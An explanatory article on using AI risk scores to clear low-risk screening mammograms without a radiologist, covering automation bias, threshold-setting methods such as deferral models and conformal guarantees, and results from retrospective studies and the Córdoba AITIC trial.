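# Automating low-risk clinical reads, and automation bias in diagnostic AI

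## What are low-risk reads and automation bias?

Screening programmes look for disease in people who have no symptoms, so most of the examinations are normal. In breast screening, a radiographer takes a set of breast X-rays, called a mammogram, and a clinician checks it for signs of cancer. Women are screened every two years in Norway and every three in the United Kingdom. A read is one clinician's interpretation of one examination. A low-risk read is a read of an examination that very probably shows no disease, and clinicians do many of these, on chest radiographs as well as mammograms. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can give each examination a risk score, which is higher when disease is more likely. Hospitals and screening programmes therefore have to decide whether a clinician needs to read the lowest-scoring examinations at all.

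Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's better judgement. It matters for examinations that clinicians still read with AI assistance, because a reader who relies too heavily on the software can repeat its mistakes.

### From the X-ray to the result

Screening visits start in much the same way everywhere. The radiographer takes the images, usually two views of each breast, and repeats any that are too unclear to read. In England the radiographer also records any symptom the woman mentions. Under *Breast screening*, the guidance for image readers in the English programme, office staff make sure the symptom is in the national database before anyone reads the images, and readers should have the woman's earlier mammograms at hand. A reader may therefore know things that the new images do not show.

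*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) divides the world's screening programmes into those that use single reading, mainly in the United States, and those that use double reading, in other countries.

Under single reading, one physician interprets the mammogram, and no second reader checks a normal result. The physician assigns the mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. The categories run from negative and benign, through probably benign, to suspicious and highly suggestive of malignancy. A physician who needs more images before deciding marks the report "incomplete", and the woman returns for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this process. The *Important Information* page on its amended rules gives a facility seven days from the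 read to send out a suspicious result. The FDA also requires that every woman receive a plain-language summary within 30 days of the examination. Each physician's yearly audit must cover the recall rate (the share of screened people called back for further tests), the cancer detection rate, and the share of positive results that turn out to be cancer, but none of these figures directly measures how many cancers the physician missed.

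*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes double reading in Norway. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give 1 to both breasts, the woman gets a normal result. If either gives a 2 or higher, the examination goes to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall her. In 2024, out of every 10,000 examinations, 720 went to consensus, 320 led to a recall and 63 to a cancer diagnosis. The other 9,280 examinations took 18,560 reads, all of which ended in the lowest score. These reads make up most of the work that AI might take over. Germany also uses two independent readers, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists there interpreting hundreds of images a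 week, most of them without any sign of cancer.

England leaves more to local choice. The second reader may or may not see what the first one decided, and a reader who does see it can lean on a colleague much as one might lean on software. A panel or a third reader then arbitrates. Some services send only disagreements to arbitration, while others send every examination that either reader flagged. The woman should have her result within two weeks. (If it is normal, the English paperwork calls the outcome "routine recall", which means only that she returns to the ordinary schedule.)

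According to the English guidance, an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot find more cancers, because a cancer that both readers passed as normal never reaches arbitration. Only the second reader can catch a cancer that the first reader missed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of ways to fit AI into double reading, reports that double reading improves cancer detection but doubles the reading work. Most European countries use double reading, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* also favour it, in a conditional recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence.

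### The accuracy measures

An invented example shows how to measure what a rule-out would miss. Suppose an AI system scores 10,000 screening mammograms, and 60 of the women have breast cancer, a share close to the Norwegian one. The programme picks a rule-out threshold, the risk score at or below which it treats an examination as normal without a clinician. (Developers usually choose the threshold on old examinations whose outcomes they already know.) The results come out like this:

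| | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold: clinicians read | 57 | 3,943 | 4,000 |
| At or below the threshold: no clinician reads | 3 | 5,997 | 6,000 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Five measures follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all examinations in which disease is present: 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%.
- Sensitivity is the share of examinations with disease that the test flags: 57 of 60, or 95%.
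- Specificity is the share of disease-free examinations that the test clears: 5,997 of 9,940, or about 60%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared examinations that really are free of disease: 5,997 of 6,000, or 99.95%.
- The false omission rate is what remains when one subtracts the negative predictive value from 1. It is the share of cleared examinations in which disease is present: 3 of 6,000, or 0.05%.

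A negative predictive value of 99.95% is high mostly because cancer is rare. If the programme had ignored the AI system and cleared 6,000 examinations at random, it would have expected to miss 36 cancers, and the negative predictive value would still have been 99.4%. Sensitivity would have been much lower, since clinicians would have had only 24 of the 60 cancers left to find, rather than 57. A false omission rate therefore means little without the prevalence. Here it is a twelfth of the prevalence, which is a real achievement, but the three missed cancers still represent one in 20 of the women who had cancer, as well as one in 2,000 of the women whom the programme cleared.

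The false omission rate also changes with the population. In a clinic where 6% of the women have cancer, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would clear about 5,700 of 10,000 examinations, including 30 with cancer. The false omission rate would be roughly ten times as high.

A study can count a cancer as present only if someone eventually finds it. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, three months longer than the British screening interval, so that they could also count interval cancers (those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next scheduled screen) and cancers found at the next screen. A study that counts only the cancers found at the original screen will usually report a higher sensitivity, because it leaves out the ones that everybody missed.

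### What AI may decide

AI can enter this pathway in several roles, and they differ in how much depends on the software.

In its most limited role, the software marks suspicious areas, sometimes with a score, and the clinician reads the whole examination and makes every decision. Older computer-aided detection programs worked this way.

Sorting the worklist gives the software more influence, because the risk score may determine which examinations clinicians read first or how many clinicians read each one. Hovda and colleagues describe a scheme in which low-scoring mammograms get one reader and high-scoring ones get two. This kind of sorting is usually called triage, but people also use that word for schemes in which no clinician reads the lowest-scoring examinations.

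A programme with double reading can also let AI replace one of the two readers, so that the AI output counts as a read. If the software and the human reader both find nothing, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case can go to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues developed their system for this role. They note that the programme must keep a second human reader available, because the software cannot process every examination, and that the National Health Service (NHS) programme still requires both readers to be human. The European Commission's guideline group suggests AI support for double reading but advises against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. The evidence for both suggestions is of very low certainty.

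In all of these roles, a clinician sees every examination. With an automatic normal report, AI issues a normal result for any examination at or below the rule-out threshold, and no clinician reads it. Clinicians still read every examination above the threshold (the retained reads), so the software never diagnoses anyone with cancer. Based on their understanding of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight, Hovda and colleagues think European rules currently allow AI to replace one reader at most. They add that "overseen" still needs a definition, which might one day permit AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms.

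In an American clinic, one radiologist reads each case. If AI takes over that read, no radiologist sees the case. In Oslo, where two radiologists read each case, the same change would still leave one.

### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Others later documented it in clinical decision support, the software that advises clinicians on diagnosis and treatment. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives a fuller definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they accept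 the output without looking further.

Two kinds of error can follow. An omission error is missing a finding because the software did not flag it. For example, a mammogram might show a small cluster of calcium specks near the chest wall that, in this woman, is an early sign of cancer. The software marks nothing. A radiologist who would have noticed the specks on an unaided read sees no marks and passes the examination as normal. The cancer is found fourteen months later, when the woman feels a lump. A miss after the software displayed a low risk score would be the same kind of error, since the software still raised no flag.

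A commission error is acting on a wrong finding because the software flagged it. For example, the software outlines a patch on a mammogram where folds of normal tissue overlap. The radiologist at first correctly takes the patch for overlap, but then defers to the outline and recalls the woman. She has more images, and perhaps a biopsy, of normal tissue.

Radiologists also miss cancers and raise false alarms when they work without software, so a mistake made with software is not automatically a case of automation bias. It counts as automation bias only if the reader did worse than he or she would have done alone. Experimenters can test for this with a comparison condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for instance, compared prescribing with faulty computer alerts against prescribing with no alerts.

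Complacency, which writers often conflate with automation bias, means failing to monitor the machine properly. A radiologist who skims every low-scoring mammogram is complacent even in a week when the software makes no mistakes. Automation bias appears in the decision, when the reader accepts a wrong output. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions under which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors: the system has generally been reliable, they are juggling several tasks, and their shift is nearly over. These conditions fairly describe a busy reading room. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, so it may not always be possible to separate them cleanly.

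A reader can agree with a machine without being biased. In the invented programme, a reader who accepted all 6,000 low scores would be right 5,997 times, and that agreement on its own would not show a failure of judgement. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws on earlier research to argue that appropriate reliance depends on understanding what a system can and cannot do. Suppose a radiologist knows that the software was accurate on one manufacturer's equipment and that nobody has tested it on another's. Her trust is justified if she relies on it for the first and looks harder at images from the second, but not if she accepts both alike, even if she happens to be right all week. Readers can also err by ignoring a tool that works, which human-factors researchers call disuse.

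### Where the two subjects meet

Automatic reporting removes the clinician from some reads, and automation bias can make clinicians less accurate on the rest. In the invented programme, three of the 60 cancers fall below the threshold, so no clinician sees them. If readers then missed three of the remaining 57 because the software had failed to mark them, automation bias would cause as many missed diagnoses as automatic reporting, even though a clinician had looked at each of those mammograms.

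Ruling out examinations also makes cancer more common among those that remain. Cancer is present in 57 of the 4,000 retained reads, or 1.4%, compared with 0.6% before. Readers who know that the software has removed the lowest-scoring examinations may suspect an abnormality simply because an examination reached them.

As a precaution, a clinician could also check the low-risk reads and sign off those the AI system has called normal. That clinician would see one cancer in every 2,000 examinations, and the AI system would have scored each of those cancers as low-risk. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

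## How is the low-risk region chosen?

An AI system's risk score has no natural dividing line between low and high risk. Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, gives a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide which scores are low enough that a radiologist doesn't need to read the mammogram. Staff usually begin by running the software on old examinations with known outcomes. For each candidate threshold, they count the examinations that score at or below it and the cancers among them. They choose a threshold, fix it, and check it on examinations that weren't used to choose it.

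Most of the disagreement is about the criterion. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared two criteria on 114,229 screening mammograms taken at one American institution between 2006 and 2023. Cancer followed within 12 months of 864 of these examinations (0.76%). The records included the radiologists' original decisions, so the researchers could see what the radiologists had decided about each mammogram that Mirai would have cleared.

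Their first criterion is to maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They found the maximum at a score of 0.20. Their second criterion is that the programme as a whole must miss no more cancers than before, which led them to a threshold of 0.05.

### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

In the invented programme, clearing examinations at random still gave a negative predictive value of 99.4%. At 0.76% prevalence, a rule that called every mammogram normal would reach 99.24% and find no cancers at all. The counts in Bernstein and colleagues' tables allow a comparison with the two real thresholds:

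| | Everyone normal | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared | 114,229 | 85,220 | 41,127 |
| Cancers among them | 864 | 223 | 49 |
| Cancers expected if cleared at random | 864 | 645 | 311 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.24% | 99.74% | 99.88% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 74% | 94% |

The useless rule and one that passes three-quarters of the cancers on to radiologists differ by half a percentage point in negative predictive value. Cancer counts are much easier to judge. At 0.05, Mirai cleared about a sixth as many cancers as random selection would have, and at 0.20 about a third as many.

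Comparing Mirai's false omission rate with the radiologists' can also mislead, because Mirai's covers only the easiest 36% of mammograms and the radiologists' includes all the difficult ones. In ordinary care, the radiologists passed 104,337 mammograms in the full set as normal, and 148 (0.14%) turned out to have cancer. Mirai's rate at 0.05 is 0.12%, which is slightly lower. On the same easiest 36%, however, the radiologists recalled 30 of the 49 women with cancer, and only 0.05% of the examinations they passed as normal had cancer.

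### Three false omission rates

Bernstein and colleagues therefore define three versions of the false omission rate, each of which answers a different question about the cleared examinations.

The gross false omission rate is the ordinary one, 223 of 85,220 (0.26%) at the 0.20 threshold and 49 of 41,127 (0.12%) at 0.05.

The net rate excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed, since automation did not cause those misses. At 0.20, the radiologists had failed to recall 82 of the 223 cancers, so automation caused the other 141 misses, and the net rate is 0.17%. At 0.05, they had failed to recall 19 of the 49, so automation caused the other 30 misses, and the net rate is 0.07%.

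The adjusted net rate also credits automation with any cancers that radiologists newly find among the retained reads. They might find more because they have fewer mammograms to read and cancer is more common among them. If L is the number of cancers lost, M the number that radiologists used to miss above the threshold, r the share of M that they now find, and N the number of examinations cleared, then:

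adjusted net false omission rate = (L − r × M) / N

Bernstein and colleagues mainly use r = 30%. At 0.20, M is 66, so the loss falls from 141 cancers to about 121, or 0.14% of the cleared examinations. At 0.05, M is 129, and 30% of that is 38.7, which is more than the 30 cancers lost. This gives a net gain of about nine and a rate of −0.02%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 0.00% and reports as no missed cancers. The paper's table uses steps of 0.01, and the rate is already above zero at the next step, 0.06.

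### Testing the claim of no additional missed cancers

The finding that AI could take over 36% of the reads without any additional missed cancers depends almost entirely on r. Bernstein and colleagues call their values of r hypothetical and say the true rate is unknown. If radiologists do no better on the retained reads than they did before, automation loses 30 cancers among the 41,127 cleared examinations, or one in every 1,371. If radiologists find 10% of the cancers they used to miss, automation still loses 17.

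Dividing L by M gives the improvement that radiologists would need just to break even:

| Threshold | Reads saved | Cancers lost (L) | Previously missed cancers among retained reads (M) | Share radiologists must newly find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.11 | 59% | 84 | 97 | 87% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | more than 100% |

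At thresholds of 0.12 and above, radiologists could not make up the loss even if they missed nothing among the retained reads. A threshold of 0.20 would therefore lead to deaths that ordinary care might have prevented. At 0.03, radiologists could make up the loss with a modest improvement on the retained reads.

It is hard to say whether 23% is realistic. Some of the 129 cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case closer attention would not have found them. The same conditions that help radiologists find cancers could also lead them to recall more healthy women, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect r to change with the threshold, so a single value for the whole table is a simplification. (Whether radiologists really do better on retained reads is a question for reader studies, which a later section covers.)

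Even if automation led to as many extra cancers being found as missed, the totals would not show that different women are affected. Cancers would be missed in some women whom a radiologist would have recalled, and found in others whom a radiologist would have missed.

The number 30 is uncertain because, with so few events, chance alone could plausibly have produced anything from about 20 to 43. Follow-up lasted only 12 months, so examinations with slower cancers were counted as normal. For some women the radiologists also had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, while Mirai received only the ordinary two-dimensional images. The study came from a single site and did not break the results down by age or breast density.

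Bernstein and colleagues present this as a method for choosing a threshold and don't recommend a specific one. They suggest that once a hospital has run the software on its own data and measured r in a reader study, a regulator could set the threshold where the adjusted net rate reaches zero. In the reader study, radiologists would read the same mammograms without AI and then with AI at several thresholds. This order seems sensible, because the net rate is the safer figure to plan with until someone has measured r.

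### Referring the uncertain examinations

A single cut-off uses only the low end of the score. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed using both ends, in a scheme they call decision referral. It has two thresholds:

- If the score is below the lower threshold, the software classes the mammogram as normal.
- If the score is between the two, the radiologist reads it and decides.
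- If the score is above the upper threshold, the radiologist reads it without seeing the score, and a warning appears only if he or she is about to pass it as normal.

The researchers set both thresholds on a validation set of examinations they had kept out of training. In their main configuration, the algorithm reached 97% sensitivity at the lower threshold and 98% specificity at the upper one. They tried several pairs of thresholds and chose this one because it raised the radiologist's sensitivity the most without lowering specificity.

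They then simulated the scheme on mammograms from two German screening sites whose data had not been used to develop the algorithm. The set contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The average radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The algorithm alone was worse on both, at 84.6% and 91.3%. Decision referral reached a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, and the software correctly cleared 63% of the examinations.

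The improvement in sensitivity comes from the upper threshold, which triggers the warnings. Clearing examinations can only reduce the number of cancers the radiologist sees, while the warnings recover some. In the paper's other configurations, issuing warnings more readily with the lower threshold fixed raised sensitivity from 88.4% to 92.1% and cut specificity from 95.0% to 92.1%, while the share of cleared examinations stayed at 63%. A hospital that adopted only the lower threshold should not expect the published sensitivity.

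Decision referral has no formal guarantee. It assumes that new examinations resemble the validation set, and the results from the two unseen sites give some support for that. Two other assumptions are weaker. All the cancers were ones that double reading had found, so a cancer that both radiologists missed, and that the algorithm would also have cleared, does not appear in the results at all. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal classification and every warning. In practice, Leibig and colleagues intended to show a cleared mammogram to the radiologist as a prefilled normal report, which leaves a person to sign it. (The company Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.)

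### Learning when to defer

Leibig and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that worked best. When a hospital's data include few cancers, many pairs can look equally good. This problem was the starting point for CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

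*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a second, much simpler model added to an existing diagnostic AI system. CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI system's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether disease was present. It does not need the images. It estimates how often the clinician and the AI system are right at each score, and smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases do not move the thresholds. It then defers to the clinician wherever the estimates favor the clinician.

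The advantage depends on a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. If λ is the weight on sensitivity, the rule for scores that the software would call normal comes down to a comparison. CoDoC defers to the clinician at score z when:

λ × c(z) > (1 − λ) × f(z)

Here c(z) is the density, among people with disease, of those who score z and whom the clinician would flag, and f(z) is the corresponding density among people without disease. The software should therefore keep an examination when the clinician would add more weighted false alarms than weighted cancers. As with the net false omission rate, a cancer that the clinician would also have missed does not count against automation.

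In a test on 25,856 British women, CoDoC deferred uncertain cases to the usual double reading. Reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. But part of the drop in reads comes from CoDoC automatically issuing positive results for the highest-scoring cases, which a rule-out programme would not do.

The smoothing matters mainly when data are scarce. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC did better than the threshold search when the tuning set was small, but the two gave nearly identical results when it was large. They also looked for cases in which deferral could not help, using five commercial systems that screen chest radiographs for tuberculosis. To give the deferral model an unfair advantage, they trained it on the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate score zones. For the two strongest systems,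 it still gained almost nothing over the software alone. A hospital could run the same check before paying for a deferral system.

CoDoC's rule is optimal only if the estimates behind it are right, and it does not guarantee a maximum number of missed cancers. It assumes that future clinicians will perform like those in the tuning data and read independently of the software. The tests used old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical".

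Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers a clinician whose accuracy changes during the working week. Its method hands the clinician fewer cases as they tire, while a standard deferral model hands over nearly the same share all week. The researchers used real chest radiographs but simulated the tired clinician, so the finding is about the method rather than radiologists. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) develops the mathematics of adding a deferral rule to a model that has already been trained.

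*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) lets the system defer to a clinician and show its advice, as well as decide alone or defer without advice. Its rule minimises the expected loss from errors plus a penalty for asking a clinician. The paper claims to be the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images that people had also annotated, though CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded opinions. Showing the software's advice reintroduces automation bias, since the clinician sees it on some of the hardest cases.

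*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar combination cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0% in staging liver fibrosis on CT scans. Those percentages do not apply to mammography because fibrosis patients are not a screening population.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control can provide a kind of guarantee that none of the methods so far can, such as that the software will clear no more than 5% of cancers. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) uses it to guarantee a minimum average sensitivity for finding lung nodules, and *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) gives the formula for image segmentation, which means outlining a structure in an image.

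Applied to rule-out, the method needs a calibration set, a group of examinations with known outcomes that nobody used for training. Let n be the number of cancers in it, m(t) the number that score at or below a threshold t, and α the largest share of cancers the programme is willing to clear. The programme then picks the largest t for which:

(m(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 corrects for small samples by counting the next cancer as a miss. With Bernstein and colleagues' 864 cancers and α at 5%, the software may clear at most 42 cancers. In their table, it clears 31 at a score of 0.04 and 49 at 0.05, so the rule would select 0.04 and save 29% of the reads.

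This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a particular hospital may have drawn an unlucky one. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter alternative from Tong and colleagues, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which keeps the error below the limit with high probability. For mammograms, one would rank the calibration cancers from the lowest score to the highest and clear only examinations that score below the k-th. The programme picks the largest k for which:

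P(X ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ

X is a binomial count with n trials and probability α, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 864 cancers and both α and δ at 5%, k is 33, so the software may clear at most 32 cancers rather than 42.

The formula also gives the minimum amount of data needed. Even if the programme sets its threshold just below the lowest-scoring cancer, it needs 59 cancers to be 95% confident of clearing no more than 5% of cancers. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. At a prevalence of 0.76%, finding 59 cancers takes roughly 7,800 screening examinations, and finding 299 takes roughly 39,500, which small hospitals will struggle to collect.

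Both methods work with any scoring model, but they assume exchangeability, meaning that new examinations can be treated as draws from the same pool as the calibration set. A new scanner or a different group of patients can break this assumption, and the formula does not detect when this happens.

A guarantee can also hold overall but fail for an important group. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) gives an example from videos of surgery, in which software confirms that the surgeon has reached a safe view of the anatomy. Standard calibration kept wrong confirmations at about 10% overall, as intended, but the rate was 17% to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. Switching to a high-probability guarantee hardly helped, and neither did counting errors on disputed videos 5 or 11 times as heavily. Certifying the disputed videos separately worked, but for one of the two scoring models it reduced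 the share of safe views confirmed in time from 33% to 11%. A screening programme that wanted a separate guarantee for women with dense breasts might similarly have to give up much of its saving in reads.

One could also cap the false omission rate directly. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) takes a similar approach to facts that software extracts from medical text, accepting as many as it can while keeping the share of wrong ones below a limit. Its formula uses the error share in the calibration data without the small-sample correction, so its guarantee looks less secure than the paper suggests. A more basic problem for screening is that such a cap can permit the software to clear everybody, as any cap above 0.76% would in Bernstein and colleagues' population. A limit on the share of cancers cleared avoids this problem.

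Other researchers have tried to get the same guarantees with fewer false positives, or to apply them to new tasks. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the guarantee into the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. In tumour outlining, this cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average with the same limit on missed tumour tissue. The experiment did not test rule-out, but a similar improvement there could let software clear more healthy women for the same number of missed cancers. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) deals with whether to pass a radiotherapy plan, a decision closer to an automatic normal report. It counts an error whenever the predicted quality range lies entirely above the pass mark and the true value lies below it.

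### The cost of a missed cancer and of an unnecessary recall

Someone still has to choose α for a guarantee and λ for CoDoC. Both choices depend on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall.

Automation prevents some unnecessary recalls. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had recalled 2,444 women without cancer whose scores were at or below 0.05, and 5,803 with scores at or below 0.20. Raising the threshold prevents more of these recalls but misses more cancers, and the number of recalls prevented per missed cancer falls steadily. For scores up to 0.03, automation prevents 122 unnecessary recalls for each cancer it misses. That number falls to 37 for scores between 0.05 and 0.10, and to 26 for scores between 0.10 and 0.20.

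A programme should therefore raise the threshold for as long as the next step spares more recalls per lost cancer than it thinks a cancer is worth. The following table applies this to the published counts, with three invented values and no change in how radiologists read the rest:

| One missed cancer is as bad as | Best threshold | Reads saved | Unnecessary recalls spared | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
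| 100 unnecessary recalls | 0.02 | 10% | 593 | 2 |
| 50 unnecessary recalls | 0.04 | 29% | 1,932 | 18 |
| 25 unnecessary recalls | 0.16 | 69% | 5,246 | 117 |

Halving the value from 50 to 25 more than doubles the saving in reads and increases the lost cancers more than sixfold. In the last row, every threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 gives nearly the same balance, so the choice of threshold is only weakly determined.

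Fan and colleagues have proposed choosing thresholds by expected utility, which formalises this weighing. Bernstein and colleagues object that the relative values are hard to define and to justify, economically or ethically. They are right about the difficulty, but choosing a threshold implies a relative value even if the programme doesn't state one. Moving from 0.04 to 0.05 misses 12 more cancers and avoids 512 unnecessary recalls, so anyone who prefers 0.05 has accepted one more missed cancer in exchange for about 43 fewer unnecessary recalls and 630 fewer reads.

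Youden's J adds sensitivity to specificity, so it gives one missed cancer the same weight as 131 correctly cleared examinations, the ratio of healthy to cancerous examinations in this population. If cancer were half as common, one missed cancer would weigh as much as about 263 cleared examinations, although it would be no worse for the woman who had it. This makes the index a poor way to choose a rule-out threshold.

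The best threshold also depends on how much a programme values saved reads. Suppose a programme considers one missed cancer as bad as 100 unnecessary recalls, and 50 saved reads worth one unnecessary recall. Its best threshold then rises from 0.02 to 0.04. A hospital with a long backlog of unread mammograms might value each saved read more highly, and could justify a higher threshold than a well-staffed hospital with the same software and patients.

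## What happened when AI ruled out mammograms?

Bernstein and colleagues tested their thresholds on old mammograms, long after radiologists had decided whom to recall. In a trial called AITIC, a screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, has since applied a rule-out threshold to women's mammograms as they came for screening. The unit used Transpara, a commercial system from ScreenPoint Medical that scores each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Researchers had already simulated this approach with Transpara on stored images, and their results help explain what happened in Córdoba.

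### Simulations on stored mammograms

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, gathered 2,654 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, from nine earlier experiments in which 101 radiologists had read mammograms. The developers of Transpara, the AI system, had calibrated it so that each of its ten scores covers about a tenth of normal mammograms. The researchers tried every score as the threshold for clearing an examination. They changed each radiologist's verdict on a cleared examination to the lowest level of suspicion and kept the other verdicts.

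With a threshold of 5, radiologists would have read 47% fewer examinations, and the software would have wrongly ruled out 7% of the cancers. With a threshold of 2, the figures would have been 17% and 1%.

The paper concludes that radiologists performed about as well overall at nearly every threshold. Its measure is the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well readers separate cancers from everything else. Clearing examinations removes false alarms as well as cancers, so this measure can stay level while more cancers are missed. The 7% is also not a good forecast for screening, because about half the examinations came from ordinary clinical practice. Doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound, so a few may have been nearly invisible on the mammogram. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as before.

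They also suggested a more cautious approach, in which one reader checks low-scoring mammograms and two check the rest. Kristina Lång, the paper's second author, later led the Swedish trial that tested it.

A more realistic simulation came from Norway. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran Transpara version 1.7, the version later used in Córdoba, on 99,489 ordinary screening examinations from Stavanger and Bergen. Two radiologists had read each one. The records included 688 cancers found at screening and 195 interval cancers. Their counts show what different thresholds would have cleared:

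| Scores cleared | Examinations cleared | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 28,015 (28%) | 5 | 20 |
| 1–5 | 55,150 (55%) | 15 | 44 |
| 1–7 | 70,447 (71%) | 21 | 64 |
| 1–9 | 89,083 (90%) | 71 | 108 |

ScreenPoint treats scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, and the table supports that cutoff. Raising it to 9 would have ruled out another 18,636 examinations but missed 50 more of the cancers that radiologists had found.

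At a threshold of 7, automation would have caused at most 21 missed cancers, which is 3.1% of the cancers found at screening and one in about 3,350 cleared examinations. The 64 interval cancers had already passed two radiologists, so clearing them automatically would have changed nothing. But a woman deciding how far to trust a low score needs to count both groups, which together amount to one cancer in about 830 cleared examinations.

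The other 131 interval cancers had scores of 8 to 10. The software had rated these women's mammograms as doubtful or suspicious, but radiologists did not diagnose cancer at screening. Some of the tumours were probably too small or too well hidden for anyone to act on, but others might have been found if the radiologist had seen the score. A programme that combines rule-out with AI support on the remaining reads can therefore miss more cancers with low scores but find more with high scores.

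Bergan and colleagues also looked at breast density, because dense tissue hides tumours. In extremely dense breasts, 36 of the 38 screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. Ruling out scores of 9 or less in these women would miss the other two, but 13 of the 25 interval cancers in the same group also had scores of 9 or less, and the paper's rule-out scenarios leave interval cancers out. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 was 95% in Stavanger, which changed to a newer model of X-ray machine in 2018, and 86% in Bergen, which used only the older model.

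The results also depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Each version gave about 80,000 examinations a score of 1 to 7. Among those, version 1.7 cleared 32 screen-detected cancers and version 2.1 cleared 10. The number of interval cancers hardly changed (61 and 67). If the Norwegian result holds elsewhere, a programme that installs the newer version should miss fewer cancers than the trial in Córdoba did.

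### The Córdoba trial

In AITIC, a paired trial, each woman's examination went through both of the strategies being compared. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31,301 women who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. The women were aged 50 to 71, according to OncoDaily's detailed account of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Of these women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis.

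In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored each examination, and those scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 and could see the software's output. Everyone also received the standard reading, so radiologists still read every examination that the AI strategy cleared.

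Transpara cleared 19,917 examinations and left 11,384 for the radiologists. The two strategies compare as follows:

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 13.19% | 13.23% |

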